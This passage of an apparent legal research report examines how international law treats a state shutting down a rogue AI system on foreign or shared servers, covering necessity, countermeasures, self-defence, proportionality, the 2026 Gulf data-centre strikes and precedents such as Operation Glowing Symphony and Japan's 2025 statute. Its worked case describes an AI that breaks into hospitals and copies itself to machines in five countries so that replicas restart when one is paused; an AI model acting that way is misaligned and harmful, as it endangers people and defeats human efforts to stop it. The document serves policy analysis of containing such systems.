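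No court has decided whether it matters that a state does not know where the servers are. On the strictest view it does not, because the duty to respect sovereignty does not seem to depend on what the intruder knew, and ignorance is not among the six excuses in the Articles on State Responsibility. Force majeure does not apply either, because compliance is not impossible: a state that cannot find out whom to ask can still comply with the Lotus rule by doing nothing. If Kerr and Murphy are right, however, a state that merely looks for the location needs no excuse, because the consent rule never covered that search.

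Ignorance could still affect the remedy. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice treated its declaration that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty as sufficient satisfaction, even though Britain knew whose waters it was sweeping for mines. A state that honestly could not identify the host country might expect a similar declaration to be the only remedy for violating that country's sovereignty. It would still have to pay for any machines it broke, since the duty to repair material damage does not normally depend on fault. It would also have to show that it had really tried to find the location, and it would have a poor claim to good faith if it had avoided checking because it expected the host to refuse permission.

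Once investigators learn the country, their legal position changes at once:

- **Stop.** If the operation was wrongful and is still going on, for example because the acting state's software is still on the machine, Article 30 requires the state to end it. If necessity excused the operation, the excuse ends once the host can deal with the danger itself. Neither rule should oblige the acting state to restart the AI system. It can keep the machine paused for the short time it takes to hand control to the host.
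- **Notify.** The Articles contain no general duty to report one's own breach, and the Budapest Convention leaves notice optional even for searches it permits. But the acting state now knows whom to ask, and it cannot seek the host's consent or help without disclosing what it has done.
- **Repair.** The acting state owes full reparation if the operation was unlawful, and possibly compensation even if necessity excused it. In practice, a host that never learns of the operation will never make a claim, which is a good reason for a treaty to make notice compulsory.

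### Five unknown countries

Suppose the AI system in the worked case has copied itself to rented machines in five countries, and nobody knows which countries they are. Investigators have obtained the keys that control the copies and can pause them all at once. If they pause only one, the others will start a replacement.

| Ground | While all five locations are unknown | Once investigators identify a host |
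|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only under an advance agreement, and only if the hosts turn out to belong to it | Available if that host agrees |
| Countermeasures | No, because the acting state cannot show that an unidentified host broke its duty | Only if that host knows of the danger and fails to take feasible steps |
| Plea of necessity | Possible for the targeted stop | Still possible if that host cannot act in time |
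| Self-defence | Practically unavailable, because nobody can judge whether an unknown host is unwilling or unable | Subject to all its disputed conditions |

The acting state could try to supply the missing knowledge by sending the details of the five machines to every government it can reach. Members of the Budapest Convention already have 24-hour contact points. But a government that searches its data centres and finds nothing has not refused to act, so sending the details would seldom justify countermeasures. A government might well offer help in response, and if nobody answers, the attempt supports a plea of necessity.

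A state can plead necessity without knowing which country hosts the servers, but it must still show that it had no other way to avert the danger. If the investigators can make the machines reveal their addresses in ten minutes, and the hospitals can safely wait that long, the investigators have to do that first. They should also ask any reseller or cloud company they can identify to close the customer's account, which a provider can do without knowing which building the machine is in.

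The state also has to consider what each host might lose. In the original worked case, the machines ran only the AI system. A copy that has spread may be on a hijacked server that an ambulance service also relies on, and the acting state cannot ask an unknown host what else the server does. But investigators who control the machine can usually see what other programs it is running, even if they cannot tell where it is. They should check this before pausing the machine, and leave it running if it appears to provide an essential service.

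The power cut would almost certainly fail this test, because nobody can assess the harm from blacking out an unidentified data centre with an unknown number of customers. The strike is impossible until someone locates the building.

In 2016, the Council of Europe's experts suggested that rules on cross-border access might depend less on the location of the data and more on the location of the person who controls them. That would not help against a system nobody controls. They also suggested that the victim's location might support a claim to act across borders within agreed limits, which fits the worked case better. States have not agreed on any such limits for shutdowns.

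After a successful targeted stop, the acting state would face up to five separate legal disputes. Under their published views of sovereignty, the United Kingdom would have little to complain about as a host, while an African Union member could claim a violation. The acting state would have to establish necessity against each host that complained. It might succeed against a host that could not have acted in time and fail against one whose police were already close to reaching the machine. If one of the five machines turned out to be in the acting state itself, international law would not apply to that shutdown, and the state's own courts would ask whether the officials had a warrant.

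## How much disruption to other users is lawful when the servers are shared?

A state with a good legal ground for disabling the system must still limit the harm to the servers' other customers, of whom there are 40,000 in the worked case. Lawyers usually say that these customers' losses must be "proportionate", but the word has four meanings, depending on which body of law applies.

### Why one customer is hard to isolate

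A cloud provider rarely gives a customer a whole machine. Software divides a physical server into several *virtual machines*, which the provider rents to different customers. The servers in a hall share network equipment, power and cooling, and one control system starts, stops and moves virtual machines for all customers. An operation against a single virtual machine may affect only the customer renting it, but one against the control system or the cooling affects everyone in the hall. More than 3.6 million web pages went offline when an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg burned in 2021, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026).

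*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how American authorities could stop a runaway AI system in the United States. It ranks cutting the electricity last of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. In its main example, which resembles the worked case, an AI agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre has broken into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The paper also describes two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after the grid connection failed. A remote operation that cut only the grid supply might therefore not stop the system, and harm to bystanders is hard to justify if the operation achieves nothing.

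The acting state may also not know whom it would harm. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that cloud infrastructure is often technically opaque, "even to providers themselves". For example, a software company on the provider's customer list may have an ambulance service among its own clients.

### Four meanings of "proportionate"

A *countermeasure* must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how grave the wrong was and what rights are at stake. This rule is in Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility (not Article 51 of the UN Charter, which concerns self-defence). Tribunals make this comparison loosely. The arbitrators in the Air France dispute said they could judge proportionality only approximately, and considered the principle at issue as well as the airlines' losses. In the worked case, the injury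 is the harm to hospitals that the host state could have prevented but did not. The International Law Commission says effects on other states may also count.

In *self-defence*, a response is judged against its defensive purpose. According to O'Meara, a state may answer a cyberattack with missiles, or use more force than the attacker did, if that is necessary to halt or repel the attack. But the overall harm to civilians, other states and the international community must not be excessive. O'Meara applies this test to the whole defensive operation, so the harm from cutting power to ten data centres would be counted together.

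He also warns that a cyber operation's indirect effects may matter more than its direct ones and may be impossible to predict. If the state cannot estimate the harm to civilians at all, it may not be able to carry out the operation lawfully. He advises states to limit their first defensive operations until they know the full scale of the attack.

The *plea of necessity* involves no such weighing on the stricter reading of Article 25, under which a state may not seriously impair others' essential interests, whatever the benefit. If the operation stays within that limit, the number of people who suffer minor losses is irrelevant to this condition, although the state must still choose the least harmful operation that would work.

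Under the *law of armed conflict*, which governs how parties fight once a conflict exists, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

| Body of law | Limit on the disruption | How other customers' losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | Commensurate with the injury that the host's breach caused | As part of the measure's overall effect |
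| Self-defence | No more than ending the attack requires | All harm to civilians and other states counts and must not be excessive overall |
| Plea of necessity | No serious impairment of an essential interest | Only if they amount to such an impairment |
| Law of armed conflict | Expected civilian harm not excessive compared with the military advantage | Deaths, injuries and physical damage count; inconvenience does not |

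The first three limits belong to alternative legal grounds, so the acting state needs to satisfy only the limit for the ground it relies on. The law of armed conflict applies in addition, so a strike that was lawful self-defence could still violate it.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence of what happens when a state attacks shared servers comes from the Gulf. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which launched drones and missiles at neighbouring countries. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, though it is unclear whether it was the target. According to AWS, the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and in some cases water used to fight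 the fires caused further damage.

AWS designs its network to survive the loss of a building. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explained that AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three separate *availability zones* that can take over from one another. The zones in a region are up to 100 kilometres apart, far enough to protect against a fire or a local power failure. Chan's early report described the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier software faults that had spread around the world.

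The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so customers who had planned to switch to another zone if one failed had too little capacity left to use. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists failures at three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), at the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and at Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery service. Government bodies also relied on the affected services, according to *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (The National, 2026). Later in March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, according to *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (w.media, 2026), which cites Reuters.

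In September AWS said that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that its Bahrain region was by then effectively offline, with damage in several zones. It had taken six months to establish that some customers' data was permanently lost. Before the strike in the worked case, the acting state would have to estimate the consequences, and its estimate could easily be as wrong as the first reports from the Gulf.

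### Were the data centres lawful targets?

Under the law of armed conflict, a state may attack only military objectives. An ordinary building becomes one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt applied this test in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published in Just Security.

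Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt object that an attacker must establish a building's role before attacking it. The Intercept instead reports that the aim was to highlight that role, which would at least mean that Iran believed it already knew what the centres were used for. The question would then be whether Iran had good evidence for that belief.

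When Klonowska and Schmitt wrote in March, there was no public evidence that Amazon's data centres in the Gulf served military operations. Amazon has a large cloud contract with the Pentagon, but that does not make each of its buildings a target. A particular data centre is a target only if it serves military operations now or is expected to. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on the Pentagon's own premises, so sensitive military files were probably elsewhere. Armed forces do want computing power close to where they fight, because distance causes delay, so Klonowska and Schmitt think military AI processing in the Gulf is more plausible than storage. But under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether a building is a military target must treat it as civilian.

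Moffet and Travers go further and call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They reserve judgement on the American and Israeli forces that bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, for lack of information. The public evidence supports the view that the Amazon buildings were civilian, but it is weaker evidence of war crimes, which also depend on what the commanders knew and intended.

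Experts disagree about how to treat civilian servers when an enemy army is using others in the same building. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective, so damage to the civilian servers does not count in the proportionality assessment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and others hold that the attacker must count that damage and take feasible precautions to spare the civilian servers. On the ICRC's view, the attacker should use a cyber operation against the military servers if that would work, or hit only the part of the building that houses them. Moffet and Travers go further. They think that bombing a mixed data centre may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful whatever the military advantage, because a drone cannot pick out one tenant's servers.

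Klonowska and Schmitt say that an attacker must also consider foreseeable harm outside the building if it leads to death, injury or physical damage. The consequences for patients count if an outage stops critical medical services, but difficulty in reaching a bank account does not count unless it eventually causes something like severe hunger. The law is unsettled on whether a system's loss of function counts by itself. Most of the disruption that millions of people in the Gulf experienced in March would therefore have carried little weight in the legal assessment.

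Under present law, whether a data centre is a lawful target depends on its use. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, goes further and argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, though it also asks governments and companies to take precautions so that they do not become lawful targets. Moffet and Travers want states to house military and civilian computing in separate buildings, and compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that many of these precautions have to be taken before a war. Outside the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have also attacked data centres, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications for those attacks.

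In the worked case, too, a host government that kept its tax office's servers in a hall with separate power and cooling would lose much less if a foreign state or its own police had to shut down the hall next door.

### Does the law of armed conflict fit an AI emergency?

The law of armed conflict applies between states once one of them engages in hostilities against another, even if nobody declares war. Iran's bombardment started an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain, and the law bound Iran from the first drone. It applied whether or not Iran had any right to use force, because it binds the aggressor and the victim equally.

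The AI system's break-ins in the worked case do not start an armed conflict between the two states, because neither state is responsible for them. They also do not appear to amount to a conflict with a non-state group, which requires organised armed forces and fighting of some intensity. The targeted stop would not start an armed conflict. The strike almost certainly would if the host state had not consented, and the law of armed conflict would then govern the strike itself. The power cut is harder to classify, because states have not settled whether a remote operation can start an armed conflict by itself.

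The data centre is a military objective only if it contributes to military action. An AI system that breaks into hospitals on nobody's behalf makes no such contribution, so the data centre that hosts it is civilian. On a plain reading of the rule, the acting state may not attack the data centre, even if the attack would harm few people and save many. The proportionality test does not apply, because it covers only attacks on lawful targets.

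The acting state could argue that the AI system's operations are the military action and that stopping them is the military advantage. No court has considered this argument. It has some appeal if the system is blacking out cities, since the same operations by a foreign army would make its servers a target. But the definition of a military objective presupposes an enemy whose armed forces the attack will weaken. If any program that did enough harm could meet it, a state at war could bomb a civilian data centre because criminals were running ransomware there.

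O'Meara sees a related obstacle in the law of self-defence, which he thinks limits defensive force to military targets connected with the armed attack. The AI system's rented machines are certainly connected with the attack, but it is doubtful whether they are military. The tax office's servers are neither military nor connected with the attack.

In peacetime, the three other limits fit better because none of them requires an enemy army. If the host agreed to the strike, the two states would not be in an armed conflict, and the main legal limits would come from the terms of its consent, human rights law and the host's domestic law.

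### What backups change

Backups reduce the harm to customers. Suppose 38,000 of the 40,000 customers in the worked case keep copies in another region and can resume work there within an hour. The power cut would then seriously affect only the other 2,000, and an acting state that knew this could defend the cut more easily under any of the four tests.

Those 2,000 may matter most. *Data residency* rules often require governments, banks and health services to keep their data inside the country. Christian reports that AWS customers in this position could not lawfully move their data to a working region abroad and had to wait. The host's tax office might well be one of the few large customers with no copy outside the country. Small firms that cannot afford a second region would also be vulnerable.

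Backups can also protect the AI system. A provider's software may automatically restart a customer's failed machines elsewhere, whether they run an online shop or a dangerous program. The system may also have deliberately copied itself. According to Colgan and colleagues, cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself faster than the authorities can find it and order a shutdown.

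Backups can limit the harm that a power cut does to other users of shared servers, but they can also let the AI system restart. Neither necessity nor self-defence justifies an operation that would do nothing to end the danger. If the AI system would be running again in ten minutes, the power cut would achieve almost nothing and would still harm the customers without backups.

A similar issue arises in wartime. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* says that the military advantage of destroying a data centre must be assessed without regard to backups elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that a data centre can be a military objective even if backups exist, but they would count the backups later, when the attacker weighs the advantage against civilian harm. Destroying one of five copies of an enemy's files gains little, so it justifies little harm. Their approach is more sensible, because otherwise an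 attacker could claim the full value of the files in each of five attacks, even though the first four would leave the enemy with a working copy.

### The three acts compared

The table assumes that the ground in question is otherwise available. These are applications of general rules, and no court has tested them.

| Test | Targeted stop | Power cut | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | Proportionate | Excluded if it counts as force; otherwise depends on its length and on the harm to the hospitals | Excluded |
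| Self-defence | No need to rely on it | Only if the targeted stop cannot end the attack and total civilian harm is not excessive | Only if both remote acts would fail, and probably excessive even then |
| Plea of necessity | Within the ceiling | Doubtful | Almost certainly above the ceiling |
| Law of armed conflict, if it applies | Probably not an "attack", so the proportionality rule does not apply | Unlawful unless the halls are a military objective | Unlawful unless the halls are a military objective |

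If the targeted stop works as planned, it passes every test because the other customers notice nothing. If the software used to stop the machines could spread to other customers, O'Meara's warning about unpredictable tools would apply, and the acting state could no longer assume that the operation was harmless. Before starting, the state should know which physical servers the rented machines share with other customers and be able to reverse the command.

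If a power cut disrupts both a tax office and a bakery, the legal justification for the cut determines how each disruption is treated. A countermeasure is meant to pressure the host government, so disrupting the tax office is easier to defend than disrupting a bakery that had no part in the host's failure. Under the plea of necessity, disrupting the tax office is harder to defend, because a long outage there could impair an essential interest of the state, whereas a bakery's lost sales could not. In self-defence and armed conflict, neither is a proper target.

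Whether the disruption is lawful depends less on the number of customers affected than on who they are and how long the outage lasts. A two-hour outage that costs 40,000 firms some sales is probably commensurate with the host state's failure to protect the acting state's intensive-care wards from the AI system, and it might also fall within the limits of necessity. If one of the customers routes emergency calls, the same outage could kill people. The acting state would then be endangering patients in the host state in order to protect its own, and it would struggle to justify the operation under any test.

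Foreign customers complicate the assessment. Under the plea of necessity, a third country's essential interests count if the operation breaches an obligation owed to that country. Whether an outage in a foreign data centre breaches such an obligation again depends on the dispute over sovereignty. O'Meara's test for self-defence avoids this difficulty because it includes harm to other states' interests generally.

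The strike would destroy hardware and data as well as interrupt services, and judging by what happened in the Gulf, some of the data may be lost permanently. Warning the data centre an hour beforehand could save the staff and let some customers copy their files, but it would also give the AI system time to move.

### Measures with worldwide side effects

If a dangerous AI system had spread around the world, a government might be tempted to disrupt far more than one data centre. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed three measures that the United States might in theory take alone and at short notice. He considered them only for a system that threatened humanity or the survival of the American government.

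The first option was to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer found that the effect on the AI was highly uncertain, that the collateral damage to vital infrastructure could be massive, and that other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack. The second, shutting down the global internet, would severely disrupt essential services and probably would not work completely, because the network has many alternative routes. The third, releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system, would be more selective, but the tools might fail or escape control themselves. He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis.

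Vermeer's practical test for the nuclear option is that it must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting it, but the law would require more. The pulses or an internet shutdown would affect nearly every country, most of which would have done nothing wrong, and would disable hospitals like those the acting state wanted to protect. Both measures would very probably exceed what necessity permits, and the nuclear option would also be a use of force on an enormous scale.

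The acting state's best reply would be that the other countries were going to lose those services anyway. If the AI system was about to disable every power grid permanently, each country might be better off losing the internet for a week than if the state had done nothing. Article 25 does not specify whether to measure impairment against the situation before the operation or against what would have happened without it. The second comparison makes more sense when everyone faces the same danger, but it would depend on the acting state's own forecast of a catastrophe, and every other country would suffer if that forecast was wrong.

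## What have states done to servers abroad, and how have they justified it?

Several governments have disabled servers in other countries, usually ones that terrorists or criminals were using. The acting state in the worked case might cite these operations as precedents, but their legal value depends on whether they have helped form a customary rule.

### When practice counts as law

Lawyers call the legal belief behind a customary rule *opinio juris*. In a 1969 dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice explained that even habitual conduct is not enough to establish a customary rule without that belief, because governments do many things regularly out of courtesy or convenience.

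Secret operations do not count as state practice. In its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, the International Law Commission explained that a practice can help to form a customary rule only if other states know of it. A government cannot accept, copy or object to an operation it has never heard of. Yet secrecy is normal in this field. Kurosaki quotes a former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who called stealth and ambiguity "key attributes of cyber operations".

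An operation that becomes public without a legal explanation is only slightly more useful. A government that admits it wiped a foreign server may have thought that such an operation breaks no rule, that necessity excused it, or that the host state had privately agreed. It may also have thought the operation unlawful but worth doing. Each possibility supports a different conclusion about the law.

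A state's explanation for its actions carries legal weight only if the state claims that the law allowed them. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice gave no legal weight to American explanations that cited a country's ideology or armaments as grounds for past interventions. The court treated these as statements of policy because the United States had made no claim in them about what the law allowed.

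### Islamic State's media servers

The best-documented case is a US operation against Islamic State's worldwide media network. The United States authorised it on 8 November 2016, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*. Joint Task Force Ares, a unit affiliated with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, is thought to have carried it out. The idea came largely from a Marine reservist, who told NPR he had noticed that the group distributed its material through just ten core accounts and servers.

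Pentagon officials listed about three dozen countries besides Iraq and Syria that might be hosting the servers. They notified about 15 of these countries and acted in five or six, according to The Washington Times (2017), which cited The Washington Post. A former official asked how the United States would react if an ally's operation affected servers there without warning.

Declassified records and academic research collected in the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Ares Operation Glowing Symphony* (2018) suggest that the operation had at least some success. Another document in the Archive describes a "strident debate" among senior cabinet members over whether the United States needed to notify allies, particularly Germany.

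This debate is weak evidence of what the United States believed the law required. A government may warn an ally to avoid a quarrel even if it thinks it may lawfully act without warning, and a warning is not a request for consent. It is also unclear from public accounts whether the 15 countries the United States had told included every country where it acted. The United States had justified its campaign in Syria as self-defence, but that argument is hard to extend to a server in Germany, where the police could have seized the machine. Neither the United States nor any host country appears to have published a legal position on the servers in third countries.

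The operation is a better precedent for protecting bystanders. Islamic State's files shared servers with civilians' files, so before receiving approval, planners had to show that they could single out the group's data. Yamaguchi (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a study from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, uses this example to argue for careful testing before any such operation. The targeted stop would need similar precision.

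### Stolen medical records on ZServers

In 2022 hackers stole the data of nearly ten million customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency, traced the data to ZServers, a company in the Siberian town of Barnaul. ZServers offered criminals *bulletproof hosting*, renting them servers and ignoring requests to take material down. ASD then locked ZServers out of its own servers, according to ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement*, which cited Australia's Nine News. Boileau and Gray reported in *ASD torched Zservers data while admins were drunk* that the agency also wiped the Medibank files.

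ASD's head, Abigail Bradshaw, said the agency had deleted about 250 terabytes of stolen data in a year. That figure covers a range of bulletproof hosts, which ASD targeted with British and American partners, so it does not show how much came from ZServers.

On 12 February 2025 Australia imposed sanctions on ZServers and five Russians. Ministers stressed in the Australian Government's *Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack* (2025) that these were Australia's first sanctions on providers of infrastructure for cyberattacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025) officially confirmed the operation in October. In its foreword, the defence minister, Richard Marles, wrote that "targeted offensive cyber activity" had preceded the sanctions and made them possible.

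The company was Russian, but Powell's *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks* reports that Bradshaw said the servers were in Europe. Some were in the Netherlands. After investigating for more than a year, Dutch police raided a site in Amsterdam on 12 February and seized 127 machines, according to Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*. Australia has not said publicly whether its operation reached the machines in Amsterdam or whether the Dutch government knew about the operation.

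If the operation did reach Amsterdam, its legality would depend heavily on Dutch consent. Schmitt and Watts think a state violates the host's sovereignty if it enters a private system there without authority and destroys data, though they admit that this is a broad reading. Australia would have struggled to plead necessity while Dutch police were investigating the company. Countermeasures would have required a breach of international law by the Netherlands, and no public evidence suggests one. Private consent would resolve these problems, but the operation would then set no precedent for acting without such consent.

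Australia's public explanations do not make clear how it justifies its operations under international law. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Offensive cyber* page describes "targeted intrusions into foreign networks" and cites authorisation by the Australian government, but no ground in international law. In its threat report, the agency writes that it uses offensive cyber operations on a "proportionate and necessary basis". A government could use those words about self-defence, countermeasures, the plea of necessity or simply good policy.

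The operation was one of several. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records that operations against foreign cybercriminals that year focused on disabling their online infrastructure. Regular practice that a government acknowledges has some weight, but the reports do not identify the countries where the agency acted, so those countries can hardly respond.

### Weaker precedents

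In 2018 US Cyber Command reportedly took the Internet Research Agency offline during the midterm elections and the vote count. The agency was a Russian organisation that spread disinformation on social media and had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Yamaguchi notes that the account comes from participants who spoke to the press. The operation shows what the United States was prepared to do to an adversary, but press leaks are poor evidence of a government's legal views.

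Japanese officials list two foreign precedents for their new powers, a Canadian programme and an American operation. They say that since 2019 Canada has neutralised attackers' servers abroad to stop the theft of information from government networks. The American operation, in 2024, targeted a network of hijacked routers that Chinese hackers used to disguise their traffic. It is a poor precedent for acting abroad, because the FBI sorted the infected routers by location and removed the malicious software only from those in the United States.

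The FBI was acting under an American warrant, so its restraint does not prove that it thought international law required it to act only within the United States. In the Lotus case, France relied on similar restraint, pointing out that states had rarely prosecuted foreign sailors for collisions at sea. The court replied that this showed only that states had abstained, not that they had felt obliged to.

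*China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department announced action against two more Chinese espionage systems, QScan and QTRouter, around the start of September 2026. The action is relevant here only if some of the machines were outside the United States.

### Japan's 2025 statute

Japan has explained its legal position more fully than any of these governments. Its parliament passed two laws on *active cyber defence* on 16 May 2025. One lets officials enter and neutralise a server that is taking part in an attack. That power had to take effect by late November 2026, within 18 months of the laws' publication on 23 May 2025.

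*サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), an official explanation from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, describes how officials act against a server used in attacks. They log in remotely, for example through a flaw in the server's software, and check which attack programs are installed or running. They then stop or delete those programs, or change the settings to lock the attacker out. Foreign servers are central to the scheme because 99.4 percent of the attack traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign internet addresses.

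| | Police | Self-Defense Forces |
|---|---|---|
| When they may act | An urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, health or property from a cyberattack | The prime minister orders it after a highly organised and planned attack from abroad on important computers, when the military has indispensable skills or information |
| Who acts | Officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency | Military units, together with the police |
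| If the server may be abroad | Only the national agency's own officers, after consulting the foreign minister | The units must first consult the foreign minister |
| Approval | An independent commission, beforehand; if there is no time, officers must notify it promptly afterwards | The same |

Military personnel who guard the computers of the Self-Defense Forces and of American forces in Japan have similar powers. The Cabinet Secretariat coordinates the police and the military, as the Ministry of Defense's *アクセス・無害化措置で自衛隊はなにをするの？* (2025) explains.

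The rules for foreign servers apply whenever officials have no good reason to think that the machine is in Japan, so they can act under Japanese law without knowing which country it is in. According to the official summary, they can act without the commission's prior approval in urgent cases. The summary mentions no such exception to the consultation with the foreign minister, who checks whether the measure is lawful under international law. The commission must also report to the Diet how many operations it approved and how many it learned of afterwards. These reports will show how often Japan uses the power, but not necessarily where.

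The Japanese government argues that even if an operation violates another state's sovereignty, Japan can rely on doctrines such as necessity to stay within international law. A government panel of experts had preferred necessity to countermeasures, which are harder to use in practice because they require proof that the other state broke the law first. The minister in charge told the Diet that international law permits such operations in certain circumstances.

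Japan's explanation of its statute is better evidence of legal belief than any of the operations, because Japan publicly tied a specific kind of act to a specific legal ground. The statute itself is weaker evidence than the explanation. Kurosaki makes the same distinction about laws that keep data inside a country, arguing that other states may come to treat the shared justifications, not the legislation, as *opinio juris*. But Japan's explanation supports only a plea of necessity, with all its conditions, and not a general right to enter foreign servers.

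Japanese law may also allow operations that those conditions would not. The police need only an urgent risk of serious harm, a lower threshold than Article 25 sets. The 2022 security strategy behind the statute aimed at "eliminating in advance the possibility of serious cyberattacks", as translated in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*.

During the debates, the government gave the example of malicious software that lies dormant on ordinary internet-connected devices and regularly contacts its controller. Yamaguchi thinks the peril could count as imminent, because the attacker could strike at any time. That seems generous, since the ability to attack at any time does not show that an attack is coming. Yamaguchi expects the "only way" condition to be hard to prove, and advises officials to plan milder steps in advance. Harada, in *能動的サイバー防御の地平*, considers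 the international law on active measures in another state's territory still unsettled.

In the worked case, the police power looks more suitable than the prime minister's order to the military. The police may act on attack traffic that threatens serious harm, apparently without showing who is behind it. The prime minister's order requires an organised and planned act by someone outside Japan, and an AI system that nobody directs may not qualify. The government also told the Diet that it did not expect neutralisation to cause physical damage or seriously affect a server's normal functions, which fits the targeted stop but not the power cut.

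### Other national laws

Under Canada's 2019 statute on its signals intelligence agency, the defence minister must consult the foreign minister before authorising operations to defend Canadian networks, and needs the foreign minister's request or consent for other active operations abroad. Germany has been drafting a law to authorise offensive cyber operations outside its borders, according to UNITED24 Media's *Dutch Police Seize 800 Servers in Major Europe-Wide Crackdown*. If Germany enacts it, other governments will learn more about the current state of international law from Germany's legal justification than from the power itself.

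### What does a host's silence mean?

No host government appears to have protested publicly about the operations against Islamic State or ZServers. In March 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that because many states had said nothing about countless publicly known intrusions into foreign networks, one could not conclude that states agreed on a ban on all such operations. He did not argue that this silence proved a right to carry them out. His argument is weaker now that the African Union has formally declared any unauthorised access to foreign networks unlawful.

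A host state may say nothing because it accepts that the operation was lawful, or because it privately agreed to it, as some of the governments that the Pentagon notified in 2016 may have done.

Political convenience explains states' silence just as well. Few governments want to defend servers that held terrorist propaganda or stolen medical records, quarrel with an ally, or admit that criminals were using data centres on their territory. Some run similar operations themselves and may not want to condemn the practice.

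Or the host state may not know what happened. The Pentagon notified fewer than half of the countries on its list, and a hosting company whose customer's files disappear has little reason to suspect a foreign government.

In the Islamic State case, the explanation probably differs from country to country. For ZServers, private consent or convenience seems more likely than ignorance, at least since Australia acknowledged the operation. Of these explanations, only a belief that the operation was lawful would help to form a customary rule permitting it. Consent to one operation does not imply such a rule. Outsiders usually cannot tell which explanation is right.

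International courts treat silence as acquiescence only under certain conditions. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a failure to react over time may show acceptance of a practice as law if states knew or should have known of the practice and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Two judgments show how much it takes for a state's silence to count as acceptance. In 1951 the International Court of Justice upheld Norway's method of drawing the limits of its coastal waters, partly because Britain had gone decades without objecting. Norway had applied the method openly, and Britain, with its large interest in North Sea fishing, could not plausibly claim ignorance. In 1962 the Court held that Thailand had accepted a map placing the Preah Vihear temple in Cambodia. Thai authorities had received the map in 1908 and raised no objection for many years, although the circumstances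 called for one.

In both cases, an identifiable state could see a lasting claim that affected its rights. The need to react is much less clear when a cyber operation lasts one night and the government responsible later admits it without naming the host country or giving a legal basis. A host country that has already published a strict view of sovereignty also has less need to repeat it after every intrusion.

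A host state that stays silent can also lose its own claim. Under Article 45 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an injured state can no longer invoke another state's responsibility if its conduct shows that it has acquiesced in the lapse of the claim. There is no fixed deadline. In 1992 the International Court of Justice allowed Nauru to proceed with a case against Australia, filed in 1989, over phosphate mining done before Nauru became independent in 1968.

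### Using the record for a dangerous AI system

These operations would be more useful to the acting state in diplomacy than in court. They suggest that host states seldom protest publicly when an operation is narrow and nobody wants to defend its target, so a successful, targeted operation to disable an AI system might provoke little public complaint.

These operations do not establish a legal right to carry out a targeted stop. The targets in the two best-documented operations belonged to people whom the acting government could blame, and the operation against Islamic State was part of a war. An AI system that nobody directs, in a host state that has done nothing wrong, is a different case. None of these operations supports cutting the power, which is much more destructive. Japan's position is the closest support for the targeted stop, but it is one government's view, and no operation under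 its new law is publicly known.

The acting state could set a clearer precedent than any it can cite. After the targeted stop, it could tell the host what it had done, publish its evidence and expressly plead necessity. Yamaguchi recommends similar disclosure for Japanese operations against foreign state bodies, including their reasons, purpose and legal basis. If intelligence agencies object that disclosure would expose their methods, the government can announce that it paused certain machines for six hours because they were attacking hospitals, and leave out how it got in. A host that considers the operation unlawful should say so promptly and in legal terms, because a court may later ask why it did not.

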